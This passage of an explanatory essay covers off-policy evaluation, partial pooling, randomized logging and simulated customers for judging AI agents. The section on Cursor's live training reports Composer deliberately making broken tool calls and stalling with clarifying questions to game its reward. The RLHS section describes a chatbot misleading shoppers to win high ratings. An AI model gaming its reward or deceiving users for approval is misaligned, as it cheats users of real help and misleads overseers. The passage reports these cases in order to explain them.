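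*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) analyzes how this affects the doubly robust estimator. In most samples, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the correction disappears and the fitted model's error remains. Occasionally, a huge weight throws the estimate far off. Many companies also sell access to their models without revealing the token probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate the weights.

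Random variation in the old model's replies doesn't help much in evaluating a different policy if it only changes the wording. For example, if a support agent apologizes in many ways but never offers a refund, the logs contain no examples of how customers respond to refunds.

Some of the variation in the weights is unnecessary. In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xie and He (2026) study systems that generate a list of recommendations one item at a time, where the reward depends on which items are in the list but not on their order. They merge the different orders and compute one weight for the set. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes simulating the new agent's interactions, which avoids the weights altogether.

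Xiang and colleagues instead compare replies by meaning. Their method, OTROPE, starts with people's ratings of an old model's replies and a set of unrated replies from a new model. Several small language models act as judges and score both sets. An embedding turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE then chooses weights that make the old replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible in this space, and estimates the new model's value as

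average judge score on the new replies + Σ w_i × (human rating − judge score on old reply i).

This method requires only overlap in meaning, which is far easier to achieve than overlap in exact wording. But it assumes that the judges make similar errors on texts with nearby embeddings. If two replies differ only in the refund amount and their embeddings are close, the method may correct for the wrong error.

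Xiang and colleagues tested it on two public collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer a model's replies to those of a pool of opponents. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
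| Judges with an unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

OTROPE's lead is clear for the two GPT models. For Claude, it is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 7.7 points for OTROPE. The choice of representation also matters. Replacing the embedding with simple word statistics reduced the doubly robust error to 2.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OTROPE's error to 1.3 and 0.6.

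The method's guarantee also weakens quickly as texts vary in more ways. Part of the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of human ratings and d is roughly the number of independent ways the texts differ. If d is 10, halving that part requires about a thousand times as many ratings. The method covers only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to future work.

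Grouping replies by type is a coarser solution. If the old agent apologized in 30% of chats like this one, a business can estimate the value of always apologizing even if no two apologies used the same words. But the estimate applies to apologies as the old agent wrote them, and a new model might apologize excessively. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues call the resulting difference the deployment gap in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026). They close it by having the old system write replies until one falls into the chosen group, which at 30% takes 3.3 attempts on average. This method can't produce a better apology than the old system would write, and it still assumes the log has no confounding.

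On a public benchmark of personalized text about films, the method raised the simulated reward from 0.103 to 0.236. On a benchmark of news headlines, it gained 0.048, while assigning the headlines to groups at random gained 0.040. The difference between those two gains is well within the margin of error.

### When users choose the model

Many companies want to compare language models using records of everyday use, in which users picked the model themselves. But a reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate it highly, so the ratings may partly reflect who chose each model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, ask what else a company needs for a fair comparison.

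They combine the large, confounded log with a small experiment that randomly assigns models to users. They also rerun the models on stored prompts to see what each would have written for a user who chose a different one. This replay is only partial, because the company cannot reproduce the user's reaction.

Let r*(x, m) be the average rating that output m gets in the experiment for prompt x. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the value of model a on prompt x is

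q(x, a) = average of r*(x, m) over the outputs m that model a writes for x.

The reruns show how often a model writes each output, and the experiment shows what such outputs are worth to readers who didn't choose the model. The log doesn't appear in the formula, and even a very large log can do no more than make the estimate of r* more precise.

The proof relies on several assumptions besides random assignment. The reruns must match what the model would write in real use, and the experiment must cover the same kinds of outputs and prompts. Ratings must mean the same thing everywhere. Once the prompt and model are fixed, the output must not depend on anything unrecorded about the user. This last assumption is reasonable for a single answer to a stored prompt, but it generally fails in a conversation, because the user's unrecorded state keeps affecting the model's later inputs and outputs.

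Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, with a language model as the judge. The summaries were real, but the researchers constructed the log and the experiment by resampling them to control the confounding. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model's score falls below the best model's on a scale from 0 to 1.

With 20 randomized ratings and a log of 2,000 records, the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170 and the log alone 0.0128. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment's regret fell to 0.0121, below the log's. Making the log ten times longer reduced its regret only to 0.0123. Across all 48 test settings, a method that pooled the two sources and used the experiment to determine how much weight to give the log did best on average. It came within 4.8% of the best method in each setting, compared with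 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone.

So a confounded log can be useful in practice, at least when the confounding is mild enough to leave the ranking of models mostly intact. But we can't tell from the log alone whether it is that mild. The doubly robust correction didn't reliably help. When Jin and Syrgkanis applied it to the method that used only the experiment, the error in the models' average scores rose from 0.084 to 0.161, because a small experiment spread over many models leaves few ratings for each.

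In the second test, which used fixes for software bugs, the best method depended on what the reward measured. Features learned from the log helped slightly when the reward mostly reflected the size and focus of a fix. When the reward mostly reflected whether the fix worked, relying on those features increased regret by 0.04 compared with the best method that used the log's ratings directly.

### Randomizing on purpose

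A business that controls its agent can prevent many of these problems by making some decisions at random and saving the propensities. Nothing unrecorded can then influence both the action and the outcome, because the draw determines the action. Every option in the draw also has overlap. Randomization therefore identifies the effect even if nobody understands why customers renew.

How much a business loses by randomizing depends on how it randomizes. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulate a service that recommends one of 10,000 items and wants to evaluate a policy that picks among the best ten. If the service draws from all the items equally, only one recommendation in a thousand is among those ten. Drawing from the ten items that look best according to rough estimates made the evaluation as accurate with 1,000 records as equal draws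 did with 100,000, and gave users better recommendations in the meantime. This only works if the service knows roughly which policies it will want to evaluate. Douglas and colleagues prove that equal probabilities protect best against the worst case when the service knows nothing about those policies or the rewards.

In the renewals example, withholding a discount loses about 0.2 renewals per customer. To estimate the renewal rate without a discount with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the business would need to withhold it from about 100 customers and would lose about 20 renewals. The total loss is the same whether the business withholds the discount from one in five of 500 customers or one in fifty of 5,000.

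A subscription business may reasonably accept 20 lost renewals, but experimenting with graver decisions can harm other people. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits experiments on them, and that learning algorithms can perform very badly early on, when they have little data. Sentencing defendants by lottery would produce excellent data, but it would be deeply unjust. Doctors do randomize treatments in trials, but they need to be genuinely unsure which treatment is better. A decision-maker can limit randomization to options that seem acceptable, but then the log provides evidence only about those options.

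Even a perfect log grades a policy averaged over many cases. Like Holland's comparison of averages, it does not grade one decision.

Randomizing a single decision isn't enough to estimate a different policy's value reliably. Suppose a startup flips a coin to decide whether to launch its only product, and a launch would earn £1 million. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates the value of launching as 1/0.5 × £1 million = £2 million if the coin lands on "launch", and as zero if it doesn't. The two estimates average to the correct value, but the startup will see only one of them.

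## What can be learned by pooling similar situations?

Pooling means using results from similar cases to estimate what to expect in the current one. For example, a startup that can launch its only product just once can learn from other startups' launches, and a support agent that never meets the same customer in the same mood twice can learn from other refund requests. Pooling can supply the baseline that group-relative training gets from repeated attempts. It can also show which actions have tended to work, but that requires a much closer match between the cases.

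### Baselines without a second attempt

The simplest baseline is the batch average, the average reward over all the cases in one round of training. It treats every case as equally promising. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, point out that this average is stable because it uses many rewards, but biased when situations differ. If half of a company's customers are content and renew 90% of the time, and the other half are annoyed and renew 40% of the time, the batch average of 0.65 is 0.25 too low for the content customers and 0.25 too high for the annoyed ones.

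A learned value function is a separate model that predicts the reward from the situation, like the one Hou and colleagues train for agents. The same situation doesn't have to occur twice, because the model generalizes from situations it represents in similar ways. Its predictions are good only if those similarities are the ones that affect the reward. Xu and Ding (2025) write in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that such models are unstable to train and take a lot of compute, since they are typically as large as the model whose results they predict.

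Xu and Ding use a running estimate instead. For each training prompt they keep two numbers, α for past successes and β for past failures, and update them after every attempt:

α ← ρα + r, β ← ρβ + (1 − r), baseline = α / (α + β).

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of old results. It gets smaller the more the model has changed since its last attempt at the prompt. Suppose α = 7, β = 3 and ρ = 0.9, so the baseline is 0.7. A success then has an advantage of +0.3 and raises the baseline to 7.3/10 = 0.73, while a failure has an advantage of −0.7 and lowers it to 6.3/10 = 0.63. Xu and Ding calculate the advantage before updating the baseline, so that an attempt's result doesn't affect the baseline it is compared with.

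They compared this method with GRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. During GRPO training, the share of attempts in groups with identical rewards, from which the model learns nothing, rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. The running estimate avoids that waste because it can score a single attempt. On five math competitions, the new method averaged 63.8% when the model took a majority vote over 32 answers, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Single-answer accuracy was almost the same, at 56.0% for the new method and 55.7% for GRPO.

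However, each estimate applies to a single prompt, so it helps only if that prompt recurs. Xu and Ding also start by making eight attempts at each prompt. This works for math problems, which can be repeated unchanged, but customers change between encounters. A business could keep a running estimate for each type of customer if it were willing to treat customers of that type as interchangeable. It would also need a different rule for reducing the weight of old results, because ρ responds only to changes in the model, and last year's renewals would keep their full weight even if a rival had since cut its prices.

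An inaccurate baseline doesn't bias the policy's updates on average, as long as it doesn't depend on the action taken. Suppose an agent chooses between two replies with equal probability, and a satisfied customer renews 90% of the time after either one. With a baseline of 0.65, both replies get an average advantage of +0.25, even though the choice between them makes no difference. Training on the first reply makes it more likely and the second less likely, and training on the second does the reverse. Over many satisfied customers, these changes cancel out. But after a single customer, the model has usually moved toward whichever reply it happened to pick. A poor baseline therefore increases the number of cases a learner needs, which is a serious problem when cases are rare.

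### How much weight should the wider group get?

Suppose an agent is about to talk to a customer about renewing. Of the four past customers most like this one, only one renewed, which suggests a 25% chance. Of all past customers, 70% renewed. Four cases are too few to trust, but the overall rate doesn't reflect how this customer differs from others.

Partial pooling combines the two by treating the general rate as if it were a number of extra cases. If the general rate is p and the business gives it the weight of k cases, then after seeing n similar customers

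estimate = (k × p + renewals) / (k + n).

A prior worth ten cases at 70% gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 57%. If the customer renews, the advantage is +0.43, compared with +0.75 using only the four similar customers and +0.30 using only the general rate. The table shows how the answer depends on k.

| Weight of the prior (k) | Estimate | Typical spread of true rates between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 40% | 26 points |
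| 10 cases | 57% | 14 points |
| 40 cases | 66% | 7 points |
| 100 cases | 68% | 5 points |

The last column shows how much variation between customer groups each choice of k implies. If the groups' true renewal rates follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for this calculation, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(k + 1)). Giving the prior the weight of ten cases therefore means assuming that groups typically differ from the 70% average by about 14 percentage points. A business that has seen larger differences should use a smaller k. The choice of k matters less as evidence accumulates. If 10 of 40 similar customers had renewed, the estimate with k = 10 would be 17/50, or 34%.

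Zeng and colleagues bring the same idea into reinforcement learning and estimate the weight from the rewards themselves. Their baseline for a prompt is

(1 − λ) × (the prompt's own average) + λ × (the batch average), with λ = v / (s + v).

Here v is the variance due to noise in a prompt's own average, and s is the variance of the true averages across prompts. When prompts' own averages are noisy and their true averages are similar, λ is close to 1 and the batch average gets most of the weight. In the renewals example λ is 10/14, which gives the same 57%. Their full version leaves the attempt being scored out of both averages and makes λ slightly smaller. In training runs on math problems, with 64 questions per batch and four attempts at each, this version gave less noisy gradients than a baseline that used only the other attempts at the same question.

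*Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) uses a similar baseline and states its assumption that the situations are random draws from a shared distribution. Both papers build on a result by the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James. When three or more averages are estimated at once from normally distributed data, moving them all toward a common value in the right proportion reduces the total expected error, but not necessarily the error in each case. If the four similar customers belong to a group in which 25% renew, 57% is a much worse estimate than their own average, and the business can't tell this from four results.

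Estimating λ from data is also harder when nothing repeats. Zeng and colleagues measure noise by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. A business with one result per customer must first decide which customers to group, and within a group it can't separate chance from real differences between customers.

### Which cases count as similar?

Suppose the customer is a dentist who joined through a promotion less than a year ago and has complained twice. She belongs to four groups with different renewal rates: dentists, first-year customers, people who joined through promotions, and people who complain. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it affects all the leading interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He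 proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The customer would then have one probability of renewing given that she is a dentist and another given that she has complained, and she wouldn't need a single unconditional one. The business would still have to choose which conditional probability to act on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But each added detail makes the class smaller and its statistics less reliable, until the class contains only the dentist.

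The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between reference classes the way statisticians choose between models. The main technique Cheng discusses is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which weighs how well a model fits the data against how many numbers the model has to estimate. According to a University of Kent blog post, the proposal would at least let lawyers choose reference classes consistently.

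In the renewals example, choosing classes by AIC can make the estimate jump. Suppose that besides the four similar customers there are 100 others, of whom 70 renewed. Giving the four their own renewal rate means estimating one more number, which lowers AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1. When one of the four renewed, the gain is 1.65, so the four form a separate class with a rate of 25%. If two had renewed, the gain would be only 0.33, and the four would be merged with the rest at 72/104, or 69%. One more renewal therefore moves the estimate from 25% to 69%, whereas partial pooling with k = 10 would move it from 57% to 64%.

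*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions, although they can't solve it for any one individual. Suppose one classification gives a thousand customers a 25% chance of renewing and another gives the same thousand a 69% chance. If 600 of them renew, the business knows that both figures were wrong for this group and that the first was further off. It can correct both, but it still can't say what the right figure was for the dentist. A startup with one launch can't make this kind of correction because it has no such group to check.

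The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler avoid drawing a line around a class. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), every remembered case counts in proportion to its similarity to the new one. A case consists of a problem q, the action someone took and the result r. For a new problem p, the value of action a is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum covers the remembered cases in which someone took action a. The function s measures similarity, and u measures how far the result was above or below what the decision-maker considers acceptable. An action that nobody has tried scores zero, so a decision-maker who follows the rule will stick with an action that has done acceptably and try something new only after disappointments.

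A startup must choose between launching now and waiting. Its founders remember two firms that launched early. One was very similar to theirs (0.9) and did fairly well (+1), while the other was less similar (0.3) and failed badly (−4). A third firm, with a similarity of 0.5, waited and did slightly better than acceptable (+0.2). Launching now scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.3 and waiting scores 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1, so the startup should wait. But if the founders judge the failed firm's similarity to be 0.1, launching now scores +0.5 and they should launch.

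The 1995 theory takes the similarity judgments as given. Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and Schmeidler showed in *Empirical Similarity* (2006) how to estimate them from data, by finding the weights with which past cases best predict one another. This works for house prices, where there are thousands of sales, but the startup has only three cases and could justify almost any weights.

### The same countertop twice

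Situations that look identical may still differ. Some methods for training language model agents judge individual steps, rather than whole attempts, by comparing what the agent did when several attempts at one task passed through the same state. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, show how this comparison can go wrong. In one simulated household task, the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands. The state summary is the same for both visits, but before one of them the agent has already found and moved an object that the task requires.

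Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time from the later visit and 40% of the time from the earlier one, whatever it does next. If it usually opens the fridge on the later visit and a drawer on the earlier one, opening the fridge will look much better than opening the drawer. Hidden progress confounds this comparison, just as the customer's hidden mood did in the other example.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe each decision by both the state and a checklist of what the agent has already achieved, and compare two actions only if both descriptions match. They make eight attempts at each task and split them into two halves. One half supplies the pairs of actions, and the other half's results determine which action in each pair training should favor. An attempt's own luck thus doesn't count as evidence for its own actions. The weight of each comparison is

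(difference in success rate) × n / (n + κ) × (a factor for how exact the match is),

where n is the number of attempts that support the less-tried action and κ is a constant. The middle term has the same form as the weight that partial pooling gives to a group's own results.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With two older models, the method raised average success rates by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over the same training without these comparisons. Those gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. With two newer models on WebShop, the gains were 4.0 and 5.2 points, and the run with the method did better in all six pairs of runs. In the four settings that compared ways of matching, matching on both the state and the checklist gave success rates 4.0 to 9.9 points higher than matching on the state alone.

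Close matching leaves little evidence for each comparison. In three WebShop runs with a total of 750 training updates, the method found only 1,990 usable comparisons. About 91% of them relied on a looser description of the state, and in 78% at least one of the actions was supported by only one attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational because a matched pair may still differ in ways the checklist doesn't cover. For WebShop, the checklist draws on the program that scores the purchase, but a support business has no comparable program to measure how close a customer is to cancelling.

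Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a stricter rule that requires matching histories. In their training runs, comparing matched steps gave no signal for 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld, because a step had no match or all its matches had the same result. This happened even though the agent attempted every task eight times from the same start.

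Their solution is to compare actions only when the histories match, but to use a wider set of states to estimate how promising a state is. This set includes states with shorter matching histories and, where those are few, states that the model represents in similar ways. A step then gets credit for moving the agent from a less promising state to a more promising one. The success rate was 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for the best competing method, and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 67.6%.

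Estimates from shorter and longer histories can be combined by giving each a weight of roughly n/σ², the number of cases divided by the variance of their results. Suppose the shorter history matches a broad group of 40 steps with a variance of 0.25, and the longer one matches a narrow group of 4 steps with a variance of 0.1. Their weights are 160 and 40, so the broad group gets 80% of the total, and it would still get 80% with ten times as much data in both groups. With that much data, partial pooling would rely mostly on the narrow group, which is safer if the broad group mixes states that really differ.

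### Pooling at Cursor

Cursor's live training is an example of pooling when cases are plentiful. Software on the user's computer records how the person reacts, and Jackson and colleagues convert those reactions into rewards. They then update the model, test it for serious regressions, and release it. Because the cycle takes about five hours, nearly all the data come from the model they are training or one very close to it. This mostly avoids the large, unstable importance weights needed to learn from a very different policy's data.

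Response times also fell by 10.3% in the live comparison. Detecting a gain as small as the 2.28% rise in surviving edits takes a lot of data. If 80% of edits survived before the change, the rise adds about 1.8 percentage points. For that gain to be three times its standard error, each version would need about 8,700 independent edits. A company board that makes ten comparable decisions a year would need more than 1,700 years to collect enough for both groups. Larger effects need far fewer cases. About 100 customers in each group would be enough to detect the discount's 20-point effect in the renewals example.

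Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

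Averaging over many users removes noise, but it doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer, their coding model, learned to exploit its reward. At first they discarded every example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the bad reward. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A support business would create the same loophole if it discarded chats that customers abandoned.

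The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The editing rate would have collapsed if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. The share of edits that survive can't reveal this problem by itself, since it can rise when a model attempts only easy edits. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar risk with acceptance rates, which can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

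Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when a model doesn't help them. This is true of faults that users notice quickly, but a subtle security flaw may stay in the code for years. Until someone finds it, the edit that introduced it counts as having survived.

Cursor's later post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes a problem that pooling does not solve, though the post gives no new results from live users. One session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end is a noisy guide to which decision helped or hurt. Cursor now adds feedback at the specific points where the model went wrong. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor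 has been officially Grok-ified*).

### Frequent choices and rare ones

Cursor's method suits frequent choices where mistakes do little harm and feedback arrives quickly. A bad suggestion usually wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, and the company can replace a bad version within hours. Jackson and colleagues say users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, while the model that made it is still current. If each edit took a year to judge, a team on a five-hour cycle could release about 1,750 versions before seeing its first result. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

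Cursor also has enough data to test whether its reference class is too broad. Its researchers are exploring versions for particular organizations or kinds of work, where coding habits differ from the average, and they can check whether a narrower group does better with its own version. A court deciding the first case under a new law has no other results under that law, so it can't check which older cases resemble it.

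For rare decisions, a pooled estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an investor gives a new kind of product a 70% chance of success, based on older products, and gives that figure the weight of ten cases. After the first launch, the estimate rises to 73% if the product succeeds and falls to 64% if it fails. Ten elevenths of the weight still comes from the older products, and the investor's only reason to rely on them is a belief that they were similar to the new one.

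## Can a simulator supply the missing outcomes?

A startup with few precedents for its launch might try simulating the choice it didn't make. "Simulation" can refer to several different methods. An exact fork copies a software environment partway through a task, so that an agent can act differently from that point. A learned world model predicts the result of an action from records of earlier actions and their results. A simulated person is a language model playing a customer or a survey respondent. Only a fork runs the real environment, while the other methods produce predictions that may be wrong.

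### Exact forks

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so if an agent finds the right file and then makes a bad edit, training discourages both steps. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges steps separately by forking the environment. An environment is forkable, in the paper's terms, if the same actions lead to the same results, with the same probabilities, from a restored copy as from the original.

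After an agent finishes an attempt at a software bug, their method picks up to four steps where the agent was uncertain, with a preference for steps that edited files. It restores the environment to each of those points, has the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is

result of the original attempt − result of the fork,

where a result is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the original attempt passed. If the fork failed, the original action gets +1. If the fork also passed, it gets 0, since the agent could succeed without it. A single fork is a noisy comparison because the agent's later choices can also differ between the two branches.

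Li and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 3,472 tasks, keeping only those that gave consistent results when rerun. The model then fixed 41.7% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, compared with 36.7% for a model trained with GRPO for the same time on the same hardware. Forking takes time, so their method made only 24,000 attempts during training, while GRPO made 37,824. In a smaller test, doubling the time forking took cut their method's lead to 1.4 points, and quadrupling it erased the lead.

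Li and colleagues also tested whether the forks helped only by producing more successful attempts to learn from. They replaced an original attempt with a fork whenever the fork did better. With equal computing time, this reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for the full method. Comparing actions therefore seems to provide a benefit beyond the additional successes.

A model's written reasoning is easier to restart from an earlier point, because the text up to that point is the whole state. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, have a model find the first mistake in a failed solution, return to the point just before it, and write several new continuations. They prove that if only a fraction p of states offers a clearly better action, a learner that can recognize those states needs fewer samples by a factor of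 about 1/p², or about 100 when p is 0.1. Real models recognize their mistakes imperfectly, but on a coding benchmark the method still learned two to three times as fast as GRPO.

Forkable environments can also test methods designed for settings without forks. A researcher gives the method only a log of an old agent's attempts, uses it to predict how a new agent would do, and then runs the new agent to check the prediction.

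### A world model checked against real runs

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports a test of this kind. The method takes as input the new agent and a log of old agents' observations, actions and rewards.

An encoder turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. A diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in stages, then generates the numbers for the next observation. Another component converts these numbers into a form the new agent can process. The agent chooses an action, the diffusion model generates what follows, and the cycle repeats until the method predicts that the task is over. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many runs.

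To get agents of varying quality, the researchers made versions of each agent that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. They compared the predicted ranking with the ranking from real runs. The average rank correlation over six comparisons was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect match. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, so they mainly tested whether the method ranked versions with more random actions lower. The predicted scores were far too high.

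| Task | Random actions | Real score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | None | 0.165 | 0.508 |
| | All | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | None | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| | All | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | None | 0.073 | 0.484 |
| | All | 0.032 | 0.458 |

A household agent that acted at random never succeeded, yet the method predicted a score of 0.778. A developer could use the ranking to decide which agent to try first, but not to decide whether any is good enough to release. The usual checks on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the researchers found no consistent link between how well the world model predicted that data and how accurate its estimates were.

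One possible cause is that the method steers each simulated observation toward futures that fit the new agent's likely actions. On a real website, the page that follows a click doesn't depend on which agent clicked.

### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent served them all. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

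The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering information and rarely pushing back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Prompting one model with the study's findings made some of its habits more like people's but made its overall match worse. The people were also playing roles, so the agent might do better or worse with customers who have their own money at stake.

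Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the agent always failed with simulated shoppers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated shoppers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. Averaged over difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on simulated shoppers could therefore misjudge its service to some customers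 much more than to others.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

To choose between two actions, a business needs to know the difference between their outcomes. Suppose 70% of customers renew with a discount and 50% without one. A simulator that predicts 66% and 54% is off by 4 points on each figure, but it puts the discount's effect at 12 points instead of 20. Another simulator predicts 80% and 60%, which are both 10 points too high, but it gives the correct effect of 20 points.

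In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) looked for this problem in an experiment that tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each person's answers from a profile. Their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions. But their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to human data, and all three language models were small ones that newer models have since surpassed.

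Li and Ji chose prompts by checking which ones best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The winning prompt showed the models answers from similar people. It made individual answers more accurate but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases, in one case from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Belief and action were also much more closely linked in the models' answers than in people's. The correlation between climate beliefs and climate-friendly action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation.

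*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) tested simulated customers against 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. For each experiment, the researchers created 1,000 agents, each based on a real customer, and showed every agent both versions of an advertisement. The average error in the predicted effects was several times the size of a typical effect.

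The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, but Hut and Masoero conclude that this is not clear evidence that it could tell good advertisements from bad ones. Most of the historical effects were positive, so always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation leaned toward positive predictions. The real experiments were also so noisy that two runs of the same one would agree in direction only 69% of the time.

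The researchers had the agents predict what customers had done before each experiment, when the right answers were known, and used the mistakes to correct later predictions. In 16 experiments, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. But most real effects were small, so shrinking every prediction toward zero would also have reduced the error, without showing which advertisement to use.

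More information about each person may not help much either. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 0.746 when the model had only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 when it had no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differed from one another, but the average correlation with the real answers was only 0.20.

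### Rating advice after its consequences

A simulator can also help people judge advice whose results they haven't yet seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If people rate advice before acting on it, the model can get a high rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until people have seen a simulation of what happens next.

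In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products whose features the chatbot can see but the shopper can't. The chatbot might tell a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution that two of the models have it when none does. Under ordinary training, the evaluator rates the advice before the shopper chooses. Under hindsight simulation, a language model playing the shopper first chooses a product or buys nothing, and the simulation reveals whether the purchase has the desired feature. The evaluator then rates the advice.

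The researchers scored each result separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose, and the true score ended above zero. A language model supplied the ratings during training, but the hindsight method also improved people's results and satisfaction in a later study with human participants.

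The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to distort the evaluator's expectations. But the chatbot can still earn reward from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks, training will favor recommending that brand. The experiment largely avoided this problem because a table already listed each product's features, but a simulator of a career change or a company merger would have no such table.

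### Would this customer have renewed anyway?

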